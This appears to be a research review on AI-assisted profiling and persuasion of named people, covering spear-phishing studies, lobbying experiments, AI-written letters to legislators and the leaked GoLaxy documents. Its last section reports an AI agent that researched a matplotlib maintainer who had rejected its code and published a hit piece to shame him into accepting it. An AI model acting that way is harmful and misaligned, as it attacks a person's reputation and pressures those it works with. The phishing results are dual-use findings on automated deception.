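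Collecting more material about a person brings diminishing returns, at least by simple measures. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) studied 200 public Instagram accounts and found that 10 to 15 posts were enough to capture most of the information. But they measured information by counting things like new words and names, which can miss the importance of a single later item, such as a speech in which a director explains her vote against a bond issue. They also found that models used little of the material collected. The emails written from these profiles typically included one or two true details about the person, and most of the other names in them were made up.

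Two members of Heiding's team did the same work by hand for four people, taking about 23 minutes per person for the research and 10 more for the email. Their tool did both for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues needed about three cents and 45 seconds per person. Reading thirty years of speeches this way would cost more, but still far less than forty hours of the adviser's time.

The low price of profiling matters more to a persuader with many targets. Czybik and colleagues describe a 2023 project in which Julian Hazell used Wikipedia and a language model to write, but never send, phishing emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, at a few cents per email. A lobbyist could now afford to profile every member of a legislature and the aides who brief them.

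### Profiles of foreign leaders

Intelligence services profiled individual decision-makers long before AI. In the Second World War, Walter Langer wrote a psychological profile of Adolf Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor. The best-known later example is the profiling done for the Camp David talks of September 1978, where US President Jimmy Carter brought together Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin. Jerrold Post, a CIA psychiatrist, described this work in *Personality Profiles In Support Of The Camp David Summit* (1979).

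Carter received a profile of each leader and a paper comparing how the two men thought. Sadat cared about his place in history and hated detail, while Begin was precise, legalistic and increasingly rigid. Henry Kissinger, as secretary of state, had often got past technical deadlocks with Sadat by appealing to his long-term goals.

Some of the evidence was public. Begin had written two autobiographical books, and the profilers noted that he had argued with his Soviet jailers about the details of Soviet law. They also noticed that Sadat was using the word "I" much more often in his statements. A language model could do this reading in minutes. But Post found interviews with officials and private citizens who had dealt with a leader in person especially helpful, because official reports had left out much of what these people noticed. In the director's case, they would be her former colleagues,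 and the adviser should probably spend some of his forty hours calling them, because a model that reads only documents will miss what they know.

The accuracy of such profiles is hard to judge. After 13 days with Begin and Sadat, Carter said he "wouldn't change a word". This is strong praise, but it comes from one reader and was reported by the man whose team wrote the profiles. A president who has studied a profile may also notice mostly what fits it. No one can know how the talks would have gone without the profiles. An earlier CIA study of Begin left open whether he could learn to compromise, which was arguably what Carter most needed to know.

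Other profiles have a weaker record. The review *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* notes that some of Post's predictions about leaders were wrong. Mother Jones quotes a US profile that called Fidel Castro so neurotic that he was "quite vulnerable to certain kinds of psychological pressure". Castro went on to rule Cuba until 2008. The profile's claim is almost impossible to test, because its defenders could reply that nobody applied the right pressure. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often such profiles were right.

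In a 1993 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, a former CIA officer described the agency's file on the Haitian president Jean-Bertrand Aristide as a typical long-distance assessment based on public material. The former officer wrote that the file was secret only because the CIA had compiled it.

### Guessing personality from text

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To test whether a model can infer these traits, researchers give it text from people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire, then measure the correlation between the model's scores and the questionnaire scores.

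*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.29 when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred personality from Facebook posts. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a later study of GPT-4 that found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. The literature review in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) includes higher correlations, around 0.44 to 0.45, from chats set up to assess personality. Chats in which the model acted as an ordinary assistant gave the worst results.

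Correlations of this size allow guesses only a little better than chance. If scores follow a bell curve, an adviser who uses a model to guess whether the director is above or below average on one trait will be right about 59% of the time with a correlation of 0.29, and 65% with 0.45. In the earlier example, where a wrong guess did more harm than a right one did good, he needed to be right more than 60% of the time. Even a correctly inferred trait is an imperfect guide to which letter will suit her, so the r in the earlier model of gains would probably be lower than these correlations.

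The weakest results come from real interviews. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of 555 Americans talking about recent emotional and social experiences. No correlation between the models' personality ratings and the participants' questionnaire scores exceeded 0.27, and some were negative. In a further test with another model, whole transcripts gave lower correlations than excerpts of about a thousand tokens (several hundred words).

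Yet when the researchers ran a model three times on the same interviews, its scores barely changed, so an adviser who gets the same answer twice has learned very little about whether it is right. A model's stated confidence may not help either. Researchers writing for 360info report that the model they tested often stated high confidence when it had too little text to judge from.

Zhu and colleagues used fairly small models and a questionnaire of only ten items, so their results may understate what is possible. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) reports much better results. Working from recordings of people's spontaneous thoughts and daily video diaries, the models produced scores that agreed with participants' own ratings about as well as, or better than, ratings by other people usually do. The University of Michigan's *Say what's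 on your mind, and AI can tell* notes that the study did not directly compare the AI with judgments by participants' friends or family.

The kind of text may explain part of the disagreement. People saying whatever is on their minds probably reveal more than a finance chief does in a letter to shareholders, which a communications department may have written. Training a model for the task could also help. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models customized this way did better than general-purpose ones. But to train one, the adviser would need personality questionnaires from many people like the director.

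Someone trying to persuade a director may not need to know her personality, since he can quote what she said about debt without guessing how neurotic she is. In the earlier experiments on political advertisements, matching the advertisement to a personality trait helped little, even when the trait was measured by questionnaire.

### Fraudulent emails to real people

Spear-phishing experiments are the main trials in which AI has researched real, named people and then tried to influence them. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people in 2024 through flyers around university campuses and messages to university email groups, and offered a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know the researchers would record whether they clicked a link.

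The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four emails: a message adapted from ordinary spam, one written by human experts, one researched and written entirely by AI, or one that AI produced and two of the researchers could correct. The table compares the results with those of the much larger German study, which Czybik and colleagues presented in August 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference.

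| Email | Heiding and colleagues: share who clicked | Czybik and colleagues: share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% (AI-written), 4.1% (human-written) |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | – |
| Written by human experts | 54% (one text for everybody) | 24.2% (a different text for each person) |

In the first study, AI appeared to match experts who had not researched anyone individually. According to the published version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), the experts wrote a single invitation to a research project, broad enough to interest most academics. An error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of their 24 emails, and 72% of the people who got those emails clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's 54% click rate is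 compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 71%.

The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personal details because the spam email also differed in subject and quality. Around 40% of the people who received AI emails did mention personalization as a reason for trusting them.

In the German study, human-written emails did far better than AI ones (24.2% against 10.0%). One experienced researcher wrote the human emails, spending five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing. The AI emails came from small models that the team ran on its own computers, partly to protect employees' privacy. ChatGPT produced better profiles when the team tried it on a few consenting people, so the gap probably reflects weak models more than any lasting human advantage.

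Czybik and colleagues report that personalization almost tripled the click rate, but most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they clicked less often than those who did. Among employees with public information, 32 of 547 (5.9%) clicked on a generic email, and personalization nearly doubled that rate. The emails also differed in subject. The generic ones asked people to reset a password or answer a survey, while the personalized ones offered things like conference invitations and collaborations. The researchers could have separated the effect of the personal details from that of the subject by sending some people an email written for a colleague.

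Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of AI emails into three groups by profile length. About 12% to 13% of people with short or medium profiles clicked, but only 6.3% of those with the longest profiles, who have a lot of public information and are the most relevant group for a director. Among people with equally long profiles, 5.5% clicked on generic emails, so personalization gained almost nothing, although the counts are small enough that a gain of about 4 percentage points is still possible.

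The researchers suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details. That may be part of the explanation, but the difference was slight, since a typical email contained 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. Prominent people may also get more invitations from strangers and have learned to ignore them. A better model would keep more of the details, but it wouldn't change this habit, and the director is very likely one of these prominent people.

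Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, looked more closely at which details help by asking 180 working Americans to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about them. At the first level, the emails mentioned only the person's workplace. The second level added a name and job title, the third added the person's responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker and a shared project. Each added level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised by 28% the odds that people said they would click. Someone with a 20% chance of saying they would click at the first level would have about a 34% chance at the fourth.

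Participants had supplied the details themselves, so these figures apply only when the research is accurate. They also knew the emails were fake, and an unsuspecting reader may react differently. Wrong or vague details made people more suspicious. Emails from a named person who mentioned a coworker seemed more convincing than emails from a department, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. This result fits older research, cited by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, in which using information about people's social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. It may therefore be more useful for the adviser to know whom the director trusts than what she thinks.

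### From a click to a vote

People decide within seconds whether to click on a link, usually alone, and without suspecting that anyone is trying to influence them. As far as they know, clicking has no consequences. The director, by contrast, will take weeks to decide how to vote, discuss the decision with colleagues and see her vote recorded in the minutes.

These experiments measure deception, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind. An academic who opens a fake conference invitation probably liked conferences already, and was wrong only about who sent it. A high click rate is therefore not evidence that the same model could win an argument about debt.

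Fraudsters can also succeed with methods that would usually fail on any one person. If they email 50 employees and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is over 99%. If each has a 4% chance, it is still 87%. The adviser has only one director to try. In their cost analysis, Heiding and colleagues similarly find full automation most profitable for large campaigns, but make an exception for single, high-value targets such as John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, whose email account hackers broke into.

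A fraudster who gets a click still needs the victim to pay. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used the share of clicks that lead to a purchase in online marketing, which ranges from 0.6% to 7.9%. Since so few people buy something after clicking, a click is weak evidence that someone could be persuaded to support a merger.

The experiments support the claim that AI can research individuals cheaply, and they suggest that a relevant detail can briefly get a recipient's attention. The adviser needs that attention too, and a first line about the university bond issue might get the director to read the second. But the fraudsters could pretend to be whoever suited the recipient, while the adviser has to sign his own name and say that he works for the larger chain.

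## Field experiments on legislators and other officials

Like the adviser, lobbyists usually cannot hide whom they work for. Political scientists have studied lobbying with field experiments, in which officials go about their normal work and some, chosen at random, receive a briefing, a call or a dinner invitation. The officials and the bills are real, so these experiments come closer to the director's case than a paid survey does. Only one of the experiments described here used AI.

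### Lobbyists who brought good information

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists had good relationships with legislators and let the researchers choose at random which legislators to inform about which bills.

The earliest experiment took place in March 2016 in the lower house of a Southern state and covered 16 bills to help veterans. Legislators had reasons to hesitate over some of them. One bill would have reduced state revenue by cutting income tax for disabled veterans, and business groups opposed another that encouraged employers to give veterans a paid day off. The lobbyist, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern, met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list in their offices and briefed each one on four bills. A nonpartisan staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus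 gave the same information to a separate random group, meeting 25 of 29 legislators. The researchers then recorded which legislators cosponsored the bills, a public sign of support.

The other three experiments took place in a Northern state between 2016 and 2018 and concerned college funding. In the first, a private college's lobbyist emailed about 200 legislators, asking them to tweet their support for two budget items. Each legislator also received a one-page research sheet about one of the items, chosen at random. In the second, the lobbyist repeated this a year later and also sent the sheet by post. In the third, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not contact another 100.

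The table shows how often legislators publicly supported a bill or budget item with and without the information. The adjusted difference accounts for some bills being more popular than others. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Who gave the information | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
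| Legislative staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| Trade association president | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

No lobbyist had a detectable effect. For the advocate and the college lobbyist, the intervals rule out gains of more than about 3 points. We can learn less from the trade association's experiment, because nobody in either group tweeted.

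These results are narrow. Everyone in the college lobbyist's experiments got his request, so the experiments measure the effect of adding his research, not the effect of being contacted by him. A legislator might also have found the research convincing without tweeting about it. The lobbyists arrived when the content of the bills was mostly settled, and Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may work better while legislators are still drafting. That doesn't help the adviser, who also arrives late, when the merger agreement is finished and the vote is three weeks away.

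### The same information from a different person

The veterans' experiment suggests a source effect. The advocate and the staffer gave the same information in the same kind of meeting, and each met randomly assigned legislators, so if legislators responded to only one of them, the reason was probably the messenger. Camp and colleagues think a nonpartisan staffer may be more credible than an outside advocate.

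The evidence for this is thin. The raw gap between the staffer's group and the control group was over 10 points, but by chance a disproportionate share of the staffer's briefings covered two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this cut the gap to 4 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The estimate rests on 116 observations, from only 29 legislators with four bills each. Establishing a source effect would also require comparing the staffer directly with the advocate. That difference is 5.2 points, with an interval of very roughly −2 to 13.

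An earlier experiment makes the staffer's effect more believable. Zelizer had worked with the same staffer in the same legislature a year before, and the briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, from nearly 10%. However, both experiments relied on this one staffer, who may just have been good at briefing people. Researchers would need several staffers and several lobbyists to separate the effect of the role from the effect of the person.

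For the adviser, the hospital group's own finance team might play the staffer's role. He could give them the larger chain's debt schedule, invite them to check it, and let them present it to the board. If the figures are right, this would probably help him more than another draft of his letter. The finance team is also the most likely to notice any errors.

### Dinners, phone calls and donors

Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Social Lobbying*, tested whether it matters where a lobbyist meets an official. A lobbying firm divided California's legislators at random into three groups. It asked one group for a meeting at the Capitol, invited another to a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy on social media.

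*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, reports that legislators lobbied in restaurants supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the gain from the same experiment at 12 points. The larger figure may cover only the offices that accepted the invitation, but this is a guess. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40, and a 12-point gain is about five people.

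The researchers suggest that the restaurant may have worked because people are more relaxed there and interrupted less. It may also have worked because a free dinner is a gift, or because dinner lasts longer than an office appointment. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The meetings had the least effect on legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's. One of the researchers is a partner at a lobbying firm, so an independent replication would be useful.

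Lobbyists evidently think that dinners help them influence legislators. In April 2026, a firm with clients before the Maryland legislature spent $9,275 on a steakhouse dinner for more than a dozen legislators (Ross, Muller and Hossain, 2026).

Calls and emails from voters have changed how legislators vote as well as what they post online. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents who supported a bill. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of such campaigns, the calls made legislators 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. The legislators who were called each received 22, 33 or 65 calls. There was no sign that more calls worked better, but the experiment was too small to be sure. In an earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire, an average of three emails per legislator raised support in the vote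 by 20 points.

Each of these experiments covered a single bill. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and may rarely get three emails on one subject. Members of the US Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so a few more would presumably matter much less to them.

Camp and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Yan. A phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. A constituent may argue less well than the employee, but the legislator learns from the call that someone who can vote in the next election cares about the bill.

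The adviser also has to get a meeting before he can use anything he has prepared. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organization that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet with roughly a dozen of its local members. All of these members had donated to political campaigns. CREDO Action described them as donors in its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as concerned constituents in its emails to the other 127.

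Senior staff or the member of Congress met 12 of the 64 groups of "donors" (18.8%) and 7 of the 127 groups of "constituents" (5.5%). Revealing the donations got the groups meetings with more powerful people but did not produce more meetings overall, since 52% of the donor groups got one, compared with 57% of the others. The emails did not claim that the visitors had given money to the legislator they were asking to meet.

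This experiment measured access and provides almost no evidence about persuasion. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal shares across the two groups. The quality of the writing may matter little for gaining access, since the two emails differed only in a few words about who the visitors were.

### Why lobbyists mostly help their allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that this is because lobbyists mostly provide free labor rather than change minds. A legislator cares about many issues but has little time and few staff, so a lobbyist who researches an amendment or drafts a speech lets her do more toward a goal she already had.

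Suppose a legislator has 100 hours a month for legislation and spends 20 of them on clean air. If a clean-air lobbyist does 10 hours of her work and she divides the saved time in the same proportions as before, only 2 hours go to clean air and 8 go to her other issues. The lobbyist gains more by helping the legislators who care most about clean air, because they will put more of the saved time into it.

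The lobbyist can also offer help that the legislator gets only by putting in time of her own. If he adds an hour of work for every hour her staff spend on clean air, each of their hours achieves twice as much on that issue, so she has a good reason to move time from other issues. Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying works this way, and they compare it to a matching grant. None of this help is useful with opponents, who would ignore it, and lobbyists cannot be sure that undecided legislators would use it for the lobbyists' cause.

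Hall and Deardorff do expect lobbyists to try persuasion when the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. They consider this combination fairly uncommon. The board votes on the merger in private, and the director may care a great deal about the result. But the merger still comes close to meeting all three conditions, because she is undecided and the other six votes are split evenly. So lobbyists' general failure to convert opponents is not a strong reason to think she can't be persuaded.

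Even when persuasion makes sense, lobbyists may leave it to allied legislators. They often tell these allies which colleagues are wavering and what worries them. A study that compares each legislator's votes with that legislator's own contacts with lobbyists would miss this influence, because a colleague who changed her vote may never have met the lobbyist.

Recent data fit the idea that lobbyists look for allies. In *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, Serlin and You (2025) studied lobbying of the US Congress on the environment, health care, immigration and trade. They found that legislators from more conservative districts tend to hear from more conservative groups. Lobbying had a small effect on votes, and if anything it moved legislators closer to the opinions of their districts. But US law does not require groups to report which legislators they lobby, so Serlin and You inferred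 this from lobbyists' campaign donations, and errors in this inference could hide some influence.

Serlin and You also describe an experiment by Anne Rasmussen and Simon Otjes on elected officials in Denmark and the Netherlands. Public opinion strongly affected how the officials intended to vote, while interest groups seemed only to reinforce the views of those who already leaned their way.

### AI-written letters to state legislators

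In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would treat AI-written letters as real mail. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters to write new ones, then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators.

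Legislators replied to the AI letters almost as often as to the human ones, with an overall gap of about 2 percentage points. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the AI letters got fewer replies, by at most about 4 points.

The experiment measured replies, not votes or opinions. A reply shows that an office thought a letter was genuine and worth answering, but it may not commit the legislator to anything. Some legislators in Camp and colleagues' experiments sent form emails that thanked the lobbyist for his views and praised education without taking a position on the bill.

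Kreps and Kriner did not test personalization either, since GPT-3 wrote about an issue and not for a particular legislator. Its letters contained few details about the district, and some contained obvious mistakes. One introduced "Rebecca Johnson" as a single father. Current models would rarely make that mistake and could easily mention a local school or road. Today, AI letters would probably get at least as many replies as letters from students, unless legislators have become more suspicious of their mail.

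### Whether officials resist persuasion better than the public

*More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the factual beliefs of US government officials with those of the public. The officials held more accurate beliefs, which ought to make them harder to mislead, but they were just as divided by party.

A Danish experiment shows how this can happen. Researchers gave 889 city councilors and 2,109 members of the public a table of figures on two providers of care for the elderly and asked which had performed better. Participants had to calculate that one provider had satisfied 83% of its users and the other 75%. Their politics did not affect their answers when the table called the providers A and B. But when it called one public and the other private, many people gave the wrong answer if the correct one went against their views on privatization.

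Councilors had an estimated 92% chance of answering correctly when the figures fully supported their views and a 57% chance when the figures fully contradicted them. For the public, the chances were 83% and 32%. Councilors were more accurate in both cases, but their politics did not clearly affect their answers less than the public's did.

The researchers also told some participants that they would have to justify their answers, which made members of the public less biased but councilors more biased. Politicians may have learned to use justifications to defend positions they already hold, because voters and journalists punish them for changing their minds. A director has no voters, but she will have to explain her vote to six colleagues, some of whom may remember what she has said about debt. A letter that asks her to admit she was wrong to vote against the university bond issue would be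 harder for her to accept than one that treats that vote as correct and explains why this debt is different.

More evidence may not persuade people who have already taken a side. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that giving Danish politicians more evidence strengthened the influence of their prior attitudes, though the researchers had expected the opposite. This matters for AI because its advantage over expert human persuaders seems to come largely from making more factual claims. An official with a firm position who is given 37 claims might pick out the few that suit her. Nobody has tested this in a conversation between an official and a current model.

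In other experiments, officials changed their minds. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers in the United States and found that they updated their positions in response to expert evidence, regardless of their party or whether the evidence was favorable or unfavorable. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the analysis with Lee's code and got almost exactly the same results. This rules out most calculation errors but does not show that a new group of officials would respond the same way. A newer experiment with US local officials, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, also found that strong evidence can shift their attitudes.

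In Brazil, researchers told a random group of mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters. The policy was cheap and simple, and it brought in money that the mayors already wanted.

The results conflict less than they appear to. Officials seem to resist evidence mainly when it concerns a political dispute in which they have taken a side, such as privatization in Denmark. They are more open when the question is practical and the source has no obvious stake in the answer. None of these experiments shows that officials are generally much harder or easier to persuade than other people. The undecided director has not taken a side on the merger, so she may be fairly open to evidence about it, but the adviser's employer has an obvious stake.

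### Company directors

There is very little comparable evidence on company directors. No published field experiment seems to have randomly varied the arguments directors received before a real board vote and then recorded how they voted. Such an experiment would be hard to run because boards are small, meet in private and often vote unanimously after settling their differences beforehand. Few companies would also let researchers experiment on a merger.

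Legislators are an imperfect substitute for directors. They answer to voters and parties and vote on hundreds of bills, many of which they know little about. A director votes on far fewer matters, has a legal duty to act in the organization's interest, and gets most of her information from its managers and their advisers. She has more time to study a merger than a legislator has for one line of a state budget, so she is more likely to read a good argument carefully, and she has better help finding the flaws in a bad one.

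Researchers could run a survey experiment in which they recruit directors through training programs, describe a fictional merger, and vary both the argument and the person who makes it. To reliably detect a rise in yes votes from 40% to 50%, they would need almost 400 directors in each group. The directors would have nothing at stake, but testing them would still be better than assuming that they respond like legislators or paid volunteers.

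### What an AI-written argument would change

A model could have improved the research sheets that the college lobbyist sent, but better writing probably would not have made much difference. The veterans' advocate delivered his information in person, to legislators he knew, and it had no detectable effect. The main reason legislators discount such information is probably that the person providing it wants something, and a well-written sheet would not change that.

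AI could do more to fit an argument to an official's situation. Serlin and You cite research by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson in which legislators who received survey results from their own districts were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Nakajima (2021) found that education policymakers prefer larger studies and studies from places like their own, but do not prefer experiments to weaker kinds of evidence. Using facts about the director's hospitals rather than her profile, a model could quickly find hospital mergers like the one she is considering and report what happened to the merged hospitals' debts.

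Speed should matter most when lobbyists help their allies. Models are good at research and at drafting speeches and amendments, so a small group with a good model could now offer a legislator what once took a team of specialists. If a director who favors the merger hears a new objection on the morning of the vote, the adviser could send her a checked answer before lunch. But officials can also use chatbots themselves, which makes a lobbyist's free labor less valuable to them.

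AI may also make letters from the public less persuasive. Kreps and Kriner point out that legislators learn something from a letter partly because writing it takes effort. If anyone can produce a thousand different letters in a minute, legislators have good reason to discount them all, including the sincere ones. They would then give more weight to phone calls and visits from people they can identify.

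A persuader could get around this by using AI to persuade constituents. Models have persuaded volunteers to sign real petitions, and in Michigan a few dozen calls from real voters changed some legislators' votes. If one person in ten called after talking with a model, 220 conversations would produce 22 calls. Nobody has tested the two steps together, and getting 220 people to talk with a model might be the hardest part. For the merger, the persuader would approach doctors and nurses at the hospitals, whose opinions the director might take more seriously than the adviser's.

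A better argument would not give the adviser a relationship with the director or give her a reason to meet him. It also would not change her interests. If she expects to lose her seat when the boards combine, she will still have that reason to oppose the merger after reading a letter about the debt schedule, however well the letter fits her record.

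## Reported cases of AI used on named people

Outside research, people and AI agents have already used some of the adviser's tools on politicians, officials and private individuals. Most of the evidence comes from leaks, victims' own accounts and tests that went wrong, so it is often unclear who did what and whether it worked.

### A Chinese company's files on American politicians

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of documents in Chinese. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he pasted parts into a language model to find out what they were. They were internal papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that monitors public opinion and tries to influence it. A disgruntled employee seems to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most are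 undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

In the documents, GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. It also tracks more than 2,000 other American political and public figures. Accounts of the congressional figure differ. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) puts it at at least 117 sitting lawmakers. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which relays an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, describes a dashboard with data on all members of the 117th Congress. That Congress sat from January 2021 to January 2023 and had more than 500 members. Someone may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a count of its members, or the reverse.

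The documents do not show how detailed the American profiles are or what GoLaxy does with them. Its 170 files on Taiwanese politicians each list the person's party, jobs, birthplace, residence, education and religion, and include a short biography. Much of this would appear in an encyclopedia entry. If the American profiles are similar, they contain far less than the adviser's folder on the hospital director, and nothing as useful as her stated reason for opposing the university's bond issue.

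GoLaxy planned a project that comes closer to choosing a target. It wanted to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and classify the people in them as hardline, friendly, swing or objective, with at least 1,000 in each group. A persuader would start with the swing group, just as an adviser would start with an undecided director. But GoLaxy's stated purpose was to link these people to divisive campaigns, so it may have cared more about what the public thought of them than about changing their minds.

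The most serious allegation is that GoLaxy uses its profiles of social media users to engage and manipulate people through AI personas, which are fake online identities that adapt to the person they are talking to (Benson and Goldstein, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, 2026). GoLaxy claims in the documents that its propaganda system has "already produced certain political effects", but doesn't name any. It sells to government agencies, so it has good reason to exaggerate. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever used the system to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically.

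In one campaign whose outcome is known, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies. The campaign seems to have made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced the Chinese government to change those policies.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing psychological profiling, and said it had done no work related to elections. It also said its products rely mainly on open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". A company could build hundreds of profiles of politicians from public data without specially collecting any, so this statement doesn't rule out that GoLaxy did so. After reporters contacted GoLaxy, it removed references to its government work from its website. The removal makes its claim to be independent of the government harder to believe, but isn't evidence of what it did with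 the American profiles.

Nobody has shown that GoLaxy used them to influence anyone. Former US officials told The New York Times that the government had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

When the story broke, Axios could not verify the documents for its article *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* because Vanderbilt had not yet published them. The university has since released them as an archive, Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, and other researchers have examined them. Their findings make GoLaxy look less capable than the first reports did. Doublethink Lab confidently attributed only four social media accounts to the company, based partly on GoLaxy engineers having followed or befriended two of them. Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) reports that GoLaxy's fake accounts were at an early stage, that the company had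 trouble creating personas on platforms such as Facebook, and that it was short of money.

GoLaxy's problems may not be typical, since Ohlberg describes it as one firm in a large and competitive industry. OpenAI has described another Chinese operation, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that also used AI to monitor and profile its targets.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

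Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the software faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in any new code, and because he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog. 404 Media quotes the post, in which the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had rejected good code only because an AI agent had submitted it. The agent also linked to the post in the public discussion of the code.

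In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the agent's hit piece as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code change. The rejection stood, and the maintainers later decided that they would not have used the code anyway, because the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines. The agent eventually published an apology.

The attack worked better on bystanders. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is the victim's rough estimate, and some of the commenters probably already believed that maintainers should judge code without asking who wrote it. But it suggests that an agent can win over some of the people around its target even if it fails to sway the target. In the director's case, those people would be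 her board colleagues and the hospitals' staff.

It is uncertain how much a human was involved. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator claimed to have supervised the agent very little and to have often told it to answer people without asking first. The operator also claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. The agent's instructions described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an order not to back down when it was right, but no order to attack anyone. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

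Activity logs support part of this version of events. Shambaugh found that the agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of regular activity, day and night. No person works like that, so software was almost certainly running the account. But the operator could have asked the agent for the attack in a single message, which the public logs would not show.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's guesses, and nobody can verify the operator's story. 404 Media is skeptical of claims about such agents in general, because much of the striking activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from humans.

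Under any of these explanations, the adviser should be careful about delegating. If he tells an agent to get the director's vote and stops reading what it sends, she may receive a message he would never have signed. She would reasonably blame the larger chain, whether or not he had asked for such a message.

The agent gathered material on Shambaugh faster than a person could, but he said its posts contained obvious factual errors. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell it, so the agent may have found less about him than it would about most people.

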